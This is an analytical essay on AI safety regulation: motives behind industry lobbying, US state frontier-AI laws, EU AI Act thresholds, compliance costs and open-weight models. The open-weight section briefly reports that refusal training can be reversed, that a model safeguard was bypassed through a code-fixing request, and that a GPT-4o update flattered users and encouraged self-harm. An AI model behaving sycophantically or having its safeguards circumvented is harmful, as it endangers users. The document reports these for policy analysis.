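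The opposition is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it appears. Because the bill covered so few companies, it would have burdened the leaders much more than anyone else, so a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs would have had little reason to support it. The opposition does show that these companies do not welcome every safety mandate.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to drop a planned state agency from the bill, SB 1047, and to limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe had happened. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed safety standards. Legislators made several of the changes that August, and Anthropic then sent the governor, Gavin Newsom, a cautiously favourable letter about the bill. Anthropic's argument may have been right, but the changes also removed some of the strictest oversight it would have faced. Newsom vetoed the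 bill in September.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill. Some worked for companies that opposed it, and many probably owned shares that regulation could have made less valuable. Their letter is good evidence that some people in the industry are sincerely worried, but it reveals little about their employers' motives.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relied mainly on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European commitments as having met California's requirements. Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. OpenAI and Meta both spoke favourably of it once it was law.

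A company loses nothing by praising a law that has already passed. Companies can also oppose a bill through trade groups without being named. One expert told Wei and colleagues that these groups generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Public endorsements will therefore make the industry look more supportive of regulation than it is.

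### What the opponents stand to gain

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, said the law took some account of start-ups but still risked squeezing them out and entrenching the biggest companies. The firm has invested in Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and in many start-ups that could suffer if a safety mandate covered small companies. But it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it would gain from weak rules on either group. Its warnings about start-ups therefore do not show that they are its only concern.

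Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Ng runs AI Fund, which creates and finances AI start-ups. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. If a safety mandate did benefit Anthropic, Amazon's shareholders would benefit too, so not all of Ng's financial interests favor his position.

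David Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, was President Trump's AI adviser in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The next month the New York Times reported that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article's account of his conflicts of interest, and government ethics waivers had allowed him to keep some holdings. He also had a political interest, because the administration he served was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

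Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, opposed SB 1047 and in July 2025 refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Llama models were then among the most widely used open-weight models, so a law that made developers responsible for modified copies would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI, which sold access to its leading models without publishing their weights. Meta's opposition is evidence against any theory that established firms all want strict rules and challengers all want lax ones.

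### Rival political funds

Some of these people and companies have committed money to promoting their positions. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. Wei and colleagues heard that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It favours one light set of national rules over separate state laws. The first politician it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate funds for state elections and planned to give at least $20 million to one in California.

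In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was a fifth of the amount behind the opposing group, Leading the Future, at its launch. Both sides have other donors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the early election money from AI companies and their investors opposed state safety laws.

This spending fits capture that weakens rules better than capture that entrenches the leading companies. If those companies expected large gains from strict rules, we would expect more of them to have paid to help elect the legislators who proposed such rules. But the spending also has an innocent explanation, since a donor can sincerely believe that 50 sets of state rules would be wasteful, and national rules could in principle be stricter than any state's.

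Brockman gave money to Leading the Future as an individual, so his donation does not prove what OpenAI wanted. Still, it makes OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory rules harder to take at face value. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have hoped that Congress would pass something milder than the states would. The text of the bills it later supports will be better evidence of its intentions than the announcement.

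### What each explanation predicts

A company would say at some point that it supports regulation whether it was sincerely concerned about AI safety, wanted to entrench its market position or wanted to weaken the rules. Once legislators start to write a law, what the company asks for should depend on which of these motives it has.

| Explanation | What the company should seek | What would count against it |
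|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Demanding duties that bind the company itself | Private lobbying for loopholes it could use |
| Entrenchment | Costly duties that reach smaller or open-weight competitors | Support for rules that bind only the largest developers |
| Weakening | Regulation in principle, but not the enforceable bills on offer | Support for a strong power to block its own models |

A company's endorsement of a safety mandate is weak evidence of its motives, because a company concerned about safety and one that wants to shut out rivals would both endorse it. If someone initially thinks the two motives equally likely, the endorsement does not change those odds. Suppose the company also asks legislators to exempt small developers, and that 80% of concerned companies would do this but only 40% of those that want to shut out rivals. The chance that it is concerned then rises from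 50% to 67%. These percentages are invented, and even an informative request leaves a lot of doubt.

By this test, Anthropic's record is mixed. It has supported laws that exempt smaller developers, which is evidence against entrenchment, and in June 2026 it proposed a power to block its own models, which is evidence against weakening. But the bill it circulated in October has a low computing threshold, which suggests entrenchment, and only a narrow power to block models, which suggests weakening. Anthropic may have softened the bill to get it through Congress, which a sincere company might also do.

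The weakening explanation best fits OpenAI's record up to 2026, because the company favoured regulation in general but resisted the strictest proposals that legislators might have adopted. Google's record looks similar, though Hassabis has long spoken about the dangers of advanced AI and may not share all the priorities of Google's lobbyists. Neither company has consistently pushed for rules that would burden small developers.

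Meta has been more consistent in opposing binding rules on frontier models. Its public positions fit both a commercial interest in weak regulation and a sincere belief that the dangers are exaggerated and the benefits of open-weight models are large. Each company's position suits its business, so critics who accept Meta's stated reasons and dismiss Anthropic's, or the reverse, need other evidence.

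The same test applies to investors and officials. If Andreessen Horowitz cared only about start-ups, it should have been willing to accept a law limited to the largest developers. Its opposition to SB 1047 is some evidence that it wanted weaker rules for large companies too. It could answer that start-ups depend on open-weight models and that the bill would have discouraged large companies from publishing them. Sacks passed part of the test in October 2026, when he said that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he still has not backed a bill that would impose them.

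If Anthropic raises the computing threshold when it revises its draft, that would weaken the case that it wants to burden smaller competitors. With or without that change, giving the government a broader power to block models, including Anthropic's own, would weaken the case that the company wants lax rules.

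## AI safety laws as written: who is covered and what compliance costs

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI safety, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The burden these laws place on small developers depends on their coverage thresholds, the duties that apply above them and the cost of complying.

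Illinois's law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two American laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

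| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | Same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
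| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Relief for smaller developers | Light duties and no fines below $500 million | Same, plus an exemption for university research | Same as California | No revenue exemption |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

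### California's two tiers

A company is a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When it releases a new model, it must publish a short report covering details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a danger.

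A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks of internal use, normally every three months, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

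Only large developers face civil penalties. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue would not risk one for failing to publish its report, although an employee it punished for reporting a danger could sue it.

SB 53 sets no binding minimum standard for safety, because it doesn't limit how much risk a model may pose. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if the company breaks it. The company can also lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

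### What New York and Illinois added

New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or costing more than $100 million (BillTrack50, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The final version has lower fines than earlier drafts and omits their third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

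New York still requires some things that California does not. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of a new oversight office. The statement lists the developer's major owners and contact details, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, because a model doesn't have to pass a test. But the office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so compliance costs could rise without another legislative vote.

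The text requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the office's costs but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The basis matters most to a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.001% for one that earns $50 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, all ten would pay the same percentage.

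Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit, which has no equivalent in the California or New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed, printed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency duties and examines its internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A company that becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before it must begin hiring an auditor every year.

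OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators and no members of the House voted against it, the Daily Herald reported. The bill's audit requirement adds an expense only for firms with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would do little for a developer trying to burden small rivals. The companies' support is weaker evidence that they would accept a demanding rule, because an audit of paperwork would not stop them from releasing a model.

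### The European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's basic duties for general-purpose models still apply, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

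A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

The Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply but has no revenue exemption, so a start-up with one large model has the same basic duties as Google. A fine could also take a larger share of the start-up's revenue. For a company with €20 million in annual revenue, the €15 million maximum is three quarters of that revenue, while Google's maximum is 3%. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors may still worry about it.

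### Which developers the laws cover today

None of the American statutes names a company. *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (JURIST, 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies the Illinois law regulates. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on whether they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Leading developers rarely publish how many operations they use in training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

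Registration will make it clearer who is covered, because New York and Illinois will both publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will omit frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which matter most to the argument about entrenchment.

Europe's lower threshold covers more models, and probably more companies. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code also covers the Act's duties for ordinary general-purpose models, so a signatory does not necessarily have a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

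### What compliance costs

California's official cost estimates for SB 53 cover state spending rather than developers' compliance costs. The Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Another agency estimated a one-off cost of $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, which the same bill set up. The department's estimate is only a rough guide to enforcement costs because it includes reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

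There is no sound public estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The bill's supporters told the Senate that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They were campaigning for the bill, but their claim is plausible for much of the required work. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, and a developer can satisfy the reporting duty with the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

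| Duty of a large developer | Did leading developers already do this? | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Mostly at the start, then a yearly review |
| Report on each new model | Largely | At each release |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for the state | New as a legal duty | Normally every three months |
| Incident reports | New as a legal duty | Set-up, then after each incident |
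| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs (New York, Illinois) | No | Every one or two years |
| Independent audit of compliance (Illinois) | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The amount of new work the law requires depends on the company. Anthropic had published a framework years before California required one, so it had little new to write. A newcomer that passes both thresholds for the first time has to build the whole system at once.

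Eight state employees cost $2 million a year at the Department of Justice's rates. A compliance team of the same size, at the same cost, would take 0.4% of a developer's revenue at $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the heavier duties apply. The real figure could be several times higher, since AI companies pay well and the work takes up researchers' time, but it would have to be more than twelve times higher to reach 5% of revenue.

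Complying with a second or third state's law should cost less than complying with the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how to combine their compliance programmes for the three states. All three laws also let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if Congress or a federal agency creates one.

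There is no sound estimate of developers' costs under the New York and Illinois laws either. The cost of the Illinois audit is the hardest to estimate, because no developer has to buy one until 2028 and few firms have the expertise to perform it. If only two or three auditors qualify at first, they could charge a lot.

In 2021, the European Commission published cost estimates for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. It calculated that a company selling an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates do not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models,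 which were added later. They show that a fixed set-up cost can exceed the cost of the checks on any one product, a pattern that hurts small firms most.

### How a fixed compute threshold drifts

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Andrew Ng objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so small companies without a large firm's compliance staff would eventually cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the most common criticism of the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. The bill's sponsors responded by adding a second test that limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. SB 53 dropped that test and added one based on the developer's revenue.

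Efficiency gains cause the opposite problem. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a future model could be as dangerous as one the law covers today but fall below the threshold. The table shows both effects, assuming that each year the price of computing falls by 30% and the computing needed for a given capability falls by two thirds. The starting costs are round numbers for illustration.

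| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations | $100 million | $49 million | $24 million |
| Operations needed to match a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ today | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost of matching that model | $300 million | $16 million | $0.9 million |

After four years, the threshold would cover a company that could afford only a $24 million training run, but not one that spent less than $1 million to match a model the law covers now. Missing the second company would matter little if today's models pose little catastrophic risk, because its model would pose little too. But if today's models could help someone build a biological weapon, a law that covered only the largest models would miss a growing share of the danger.

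California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year to keep it focused on well-resourced frontier developers, but the department cannot make those changes itself. Supporters said in a letter to the Senate that the attorney general could update the definition by regulation. The enacted text does not grant that power, so the threshold will become increasingly outdated until the Legislature acts.

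Compute is also getting harder to count. Early thresholds were based on the assumption that pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, accounted for about 99% of training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that later training stages had grown to 10–20% of the total by 2025. The state laws include those stages but do not specify whether to count failed runs that are restarted, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A developer close to 10²⁶ could reach different totals depending on what it includes, and has a reason to prefer the lower one. Two states with identical wording could also interpret it differently.

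A model's abilities depend on more than training. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was far smaller than the company's leading models but outperformed many of them in mathematics and coding because it worked through problems step by step before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Giving such a model more time to think can improve its answers further without changing the number of operations counted in its training.

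### Regulating companies instead of models

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulators decide which companies, rather than which models, are dangerous enough to regulate. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office shortly after writing it. The rules could, for example, cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to all of a covered company's frontier AI work.

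One argument for regulating AI developers as organisations compares them with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not change after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because a decision elsewhere in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. On this argument, some of the risks at an AI developer also come from the organisation rather than from any one model. A spy could steal the secret of a powerful training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Dozens of small models working together might also do things that would worry a regulator if one large model did them.

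Company-based coverage also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, which leaves room for dispute about whether each update qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they find, and separately before decisions that carry unusual risk.

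The state laws use a model's training compute to decide which companies to cover, but several of their duties, such as protecting whistleblowers and managing internal use, apply to the company rather than to individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step.

Each basis for a threshold fails in its own way:

| Basis | What it does well | Where it fails |
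|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A developer can estimate it before training starts | Drifts, and misses abilities gained in other ways |
| Revenue | Accounts make it easy to check; limits the burden relative to sales | A lab with billions from investors and few sales escapes |
| Research spending | Covers well-funded labs before they have customers | A company could try to split its spending among affiliates |
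| Measured capability | Closest to the danger itself | Hard to measure, and rewards developers for not looking |

Measured capability is difficult to use as a test for coverage, though it seems the most natural one because people worry about a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. The relevant abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which test results should cause concern. A developer that would face expensive duties if it discovered a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public currently depends on developers' own research to learn about the risks. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large developers to assess capabilities whether or not they expect to find anything.

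A spending threshold has weaknesses too. A developer might try to avoid it by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious. They accept that company-based rules would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies far behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good solution to that problem.

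Dollar thresholds also drift, although usually more slowly than compute thresholds. Inflation of 3% a year would cut the real value of $500 million by about a quarter in ten years. Company growth matters more for competition. A company that earned $60 million and doubled its revenue every year would cross the $500 million threshold in a little over three years, and it would probably meet the $1 billion spending test sooner.

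### Four invented developers

Four imaginary developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. In this example, the full set of duties, including an audit, costs any covered developer $5 million a year. This figure is illustrative and is not based on an estimate for any of the four laws.

- The giant earns $50 billion a year, spends $20 billion on AI research and has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations.
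- The newcomer earns $60 million but has raised billions from investors. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, and its largest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- The university group has a $30 million grant and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The university as a whole takes in $3 billion a year.
- The adapter earns $40 million. It spent $3 million turning another company's model, originally trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, into a product for law firms, and used 10²² operations of its own.

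The table shows who would owe the full duties and what share of revenue they would take.

| Developer | Compute above 10²⁶ | Compute above 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Covered, 0.01% | Covered, 0.01% | Covered, 0.01% |
| Newcomer | Covered, 8.3% | Not covered | Covered, 8.3% |
| University group | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
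| Adapter | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The middle column matches the upper tier of the three state laws, so only the giant has to meet their full requirements. The newcomer would be in the lower tier, which requires short reports and incident notices. If those cost $150,000 a year, they would equal 0.25% of its revenue.

The $5 million is only a third of 1% of the newcomer's research budget, so the burden is much lighter than the 8.3% figure suggests. The Carnegie threshold covers only companies that spend at least $1 billion on research, so a requirement that costs $5 million can never exceed 0.5% of their research spending. The states' revenue test similarly limits the cost to 1% of revenue. A test based on compute alone has no such limit, and as training gets cheaper it will cover companies for which $5 million is a large expense.

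On its natural reading, SB 53 does not cover the adapter. A company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's threshold, and the adapter used a tiny fraction of that amount. There is some ambiguity because the law counts both the original training and later modifications when it measures a model, which could suggest that the adapter's product is a frontier model. If a law did attribute the original training to the adapter, as Sacks fears Anthropic's draft would, $5 million would take 12.5% of its revenue and exceed the cost of its product. Published weights raise further problems, but under the present state laws, adapting a model does not by itself bring a small company under them. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the change used more than a third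 of the original training compute.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, the figure used in Europe and in Anthropic's draft, would bring in the university group if no other test applied. The $5 million would then take a sixth of its grant. New York exempts academic research at the state's own accredited universities, and the AI Act exempts models built and used only for scientific research. California has no such exemption, and its revenue test is unlikely to exclude a large research university, which takes in far more than $500 million a year. SB 53 could therefore put a university group that trained a model above 10²⁶ in the same category as Google.

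### How much of the burden falls on small firms

As written, the three state laws impose their expensive duties, and all of their fines for breaking the safety and reporting rules, only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds an app on Claude or fine-tunes a downloaded model has no obligations under them. These laws therefore do not support the claim that small firms carry the burden. The claim fits the AI Act better, because the Act's training-compute threshold is ten times lower and applies regardless of revenue, though reaching it still requires paying for a very large training run.

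The claim is stronger for firms that have just outgrown the exemption, as the findings of Trebbi and colleagues would suggest. A company with $501 million in revenue has to produce the same framework and audit as one with a hundred times as much. The states' laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a company some warning before the requirements apply. At $5 million a year, compliance would cost the smaller company about 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether it can compete with OpenAI.

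If hospitals and banks start asking every supplier for the kind of audit that Illinois requires only of the largest, exempt firms could still lose customers, as small web vendors did in Europe.

The state laws put little burden on small firms partly because they require little of any firm. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation is about eleven minutes of sales. The fine is unlikely to stop such a company from breaking its own framework to release an important model a week earlier, although the bad publicity might. The AI Act's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. This evidence supports the criticism that developers have obtained weak state laws more than the criticism that these laws entrench the leading developers.

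### If release required approval

None of the four laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model. SB 53 allows a company to publish its report on the day it releases the model. Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests and a power to block releases could change this, and the main burden of compliance would then be delay.

If a regulator needed three months to approve the newcomer's model, the company would spend $375 million on research while it waited, at $125 million a month. That is 75 times the cost of the disclosure duties and more than six times the company's annual revenue. Some of that research would still be useful, but investors might not pay for a second delay. The giant would spend $5 billion over the same period while taking in $12.5 billion from products already on sale. An approval requirement like this could give the giant a lasting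 advantage even if the regulator charged no fee and treated both companies alike.

Legislators could exempt the newcomer by its revenue, as the states do now. Under disclosure rules, the public loses little from such an exemption, because the company still has to report serious incidents. But if the law required approval before release, an exempt company could release a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations without any outside check, and the model's danger does not depend on how many customers the company has. A test based on spending would require the newcomer to submit its model and wait for approval. The effect on competition would then depend on how quickly the regulator worked and whether small developers could get reviews as soon as large ones.

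## Open-weight models under safety mandates

The three state laws use the same wording for developers that publish their weights and developers that don't. A closed developer such as Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, so it can read customers' requests, block some of them and switch the model off. An open-weight developer gives up this control when it publishes, because each user can then run a private copy. A law that required every developer to monitor all use of its models would fit Anthropic's existing business but would in effect ban open-weight models.

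### What an open-weight developer can and cannot do

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Can meet | Can stop distributing it, but cannot recall copies |
| Monitor use | Can meet | Can monitor its own hosted service, but not private copies |
| Keep safeguards in place after others modify the model | Largely, because modifications run on its servers | Can make removal harder at a cost, but cannot guarantee they survive |
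| Answer for downstream changes | Can inspect or refuse them | Can pay for harm, but cannot prevent the changes |
| Pass a test before release | Can meet | Can meet at a higher cost |

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as they can with a model they host themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

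Governments can also have a closed model switched off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. An open-weight developer that received such an order could remove the files from its website, ask other sites to do the same and warn users, so it could obey a law that required those steps.

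Monitoring fails for the same reason. The developer can check customers who use its own hosted version, look for misuse of modified copies that others host publicly, and put hidden markers in the model's output. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these methods still leave gaps in monitoring. This concession carries some weight because Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Reporting incidents is easier, as long as the developer has to report only the incidents it learns about.

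Safeguards are a harder case because the developer can only partly provide them. Most companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse that training using a small number of harmful examples. Removing hazardous material from the original training data works better, since a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has substantially reduced what some models know about biological threats, but another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss. A user can also supply the missing information in a request. Nobody yet knows how to filter out the skills an attacker needs without also removing those a cybersecurity team needs.

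If a law held the original developer of an open-weight model liable for everything that modified copies did, the developer could comply by paying damages. But it couldn't refuse a dangerous customer or charge more for risky uses, and it might not be able to show which of several companies had introduced a fault. Closed developers face some of the same risk, because customers have used their fine-tuning services to override safeguards, but they can inspect the customer's training data and cancel the account.

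An open-weight developer can submit a model for testing before release, but the result depends on what the evaluators test. Suppose two companies each build a model that can complete 40% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks, and the law bars the release of any model that completes more than 5%. The company with the closed model adds filters that reduce its figure to 2%. If evaluators test each model as an attacker could use it, the closed model passes and the open-weight model fails, because an attacker would delete any filters on it. If they test both without filters, both fail.

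The unequal result is fair if the closed model's filters work, but they sometimes fail. TechCentral reported that, by Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers got past a Fable 5 safeguard by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. An evaluator who trusted closed developers' filters without testing them would give those developers an unearned advantage. Testing an open-weight model thoroughly also takes more work, because evaluators have to fine-tune it for harm themselves to see what an attacker could get out of it.

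### Where the European exemption stops

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source general-purpose models. Their developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare it for businesses that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers still have to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

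To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, and developers that charge for the model itself. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, has restrictions on use, according to a table by the research organisation Epoch AI, and these could disqualify it, depending on what they forbid.

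The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk, normally at 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The exemption therefore reduces paperwork for ordinary models but does not remove the duties that are hardest for open-weight developers to meet.

Few open-weight models may have reached that point by early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just over half the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which may have taken more than ten times as much computing power, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Newer open-weight models may have used more than K2.5. Still, current laws seem to burden the models that critics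 want to protect very little, and they also miss some models that are nearly as capable as ones they cover. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but the American states cannot.

### Hassabis's single test for open and closed models

Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body that would review every frontier model, open or closed, wherever its developer is based, according to TechCentral. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review for up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

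Rules that covered open-weight and closed developers equally would still affect them differently. TechCentral expects Anthropic would have handled Fable 5's flaw under this regime through managed patching after release. Moonshot could publish a patched Kimi, but users who preferred the flawed version would keep it. An open-weight developer would therefore have to get the model right the first time, and might reasonably want a longer review than a closed competitor would.

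The exemption also needs to define "start-up". Defining it by age could exempt a company that has raised billions and trained a frontier model. Defining it by number of customers could exempt a developer whose weights millions of people have downloaded without paying. An exemption based on research spending, as in the Carnegie proposal, would avoid both problems.

Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The body could refuse approval to American cloud companies that host those models. That would cover most business customers, but not someone who downloads the weights from a foreign website.

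### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. It had measured a gap of about three months in October 2025. Townhall's figure of four months was therefore about right, but these two measurements do not support its forecast that the gap "closes on its own".

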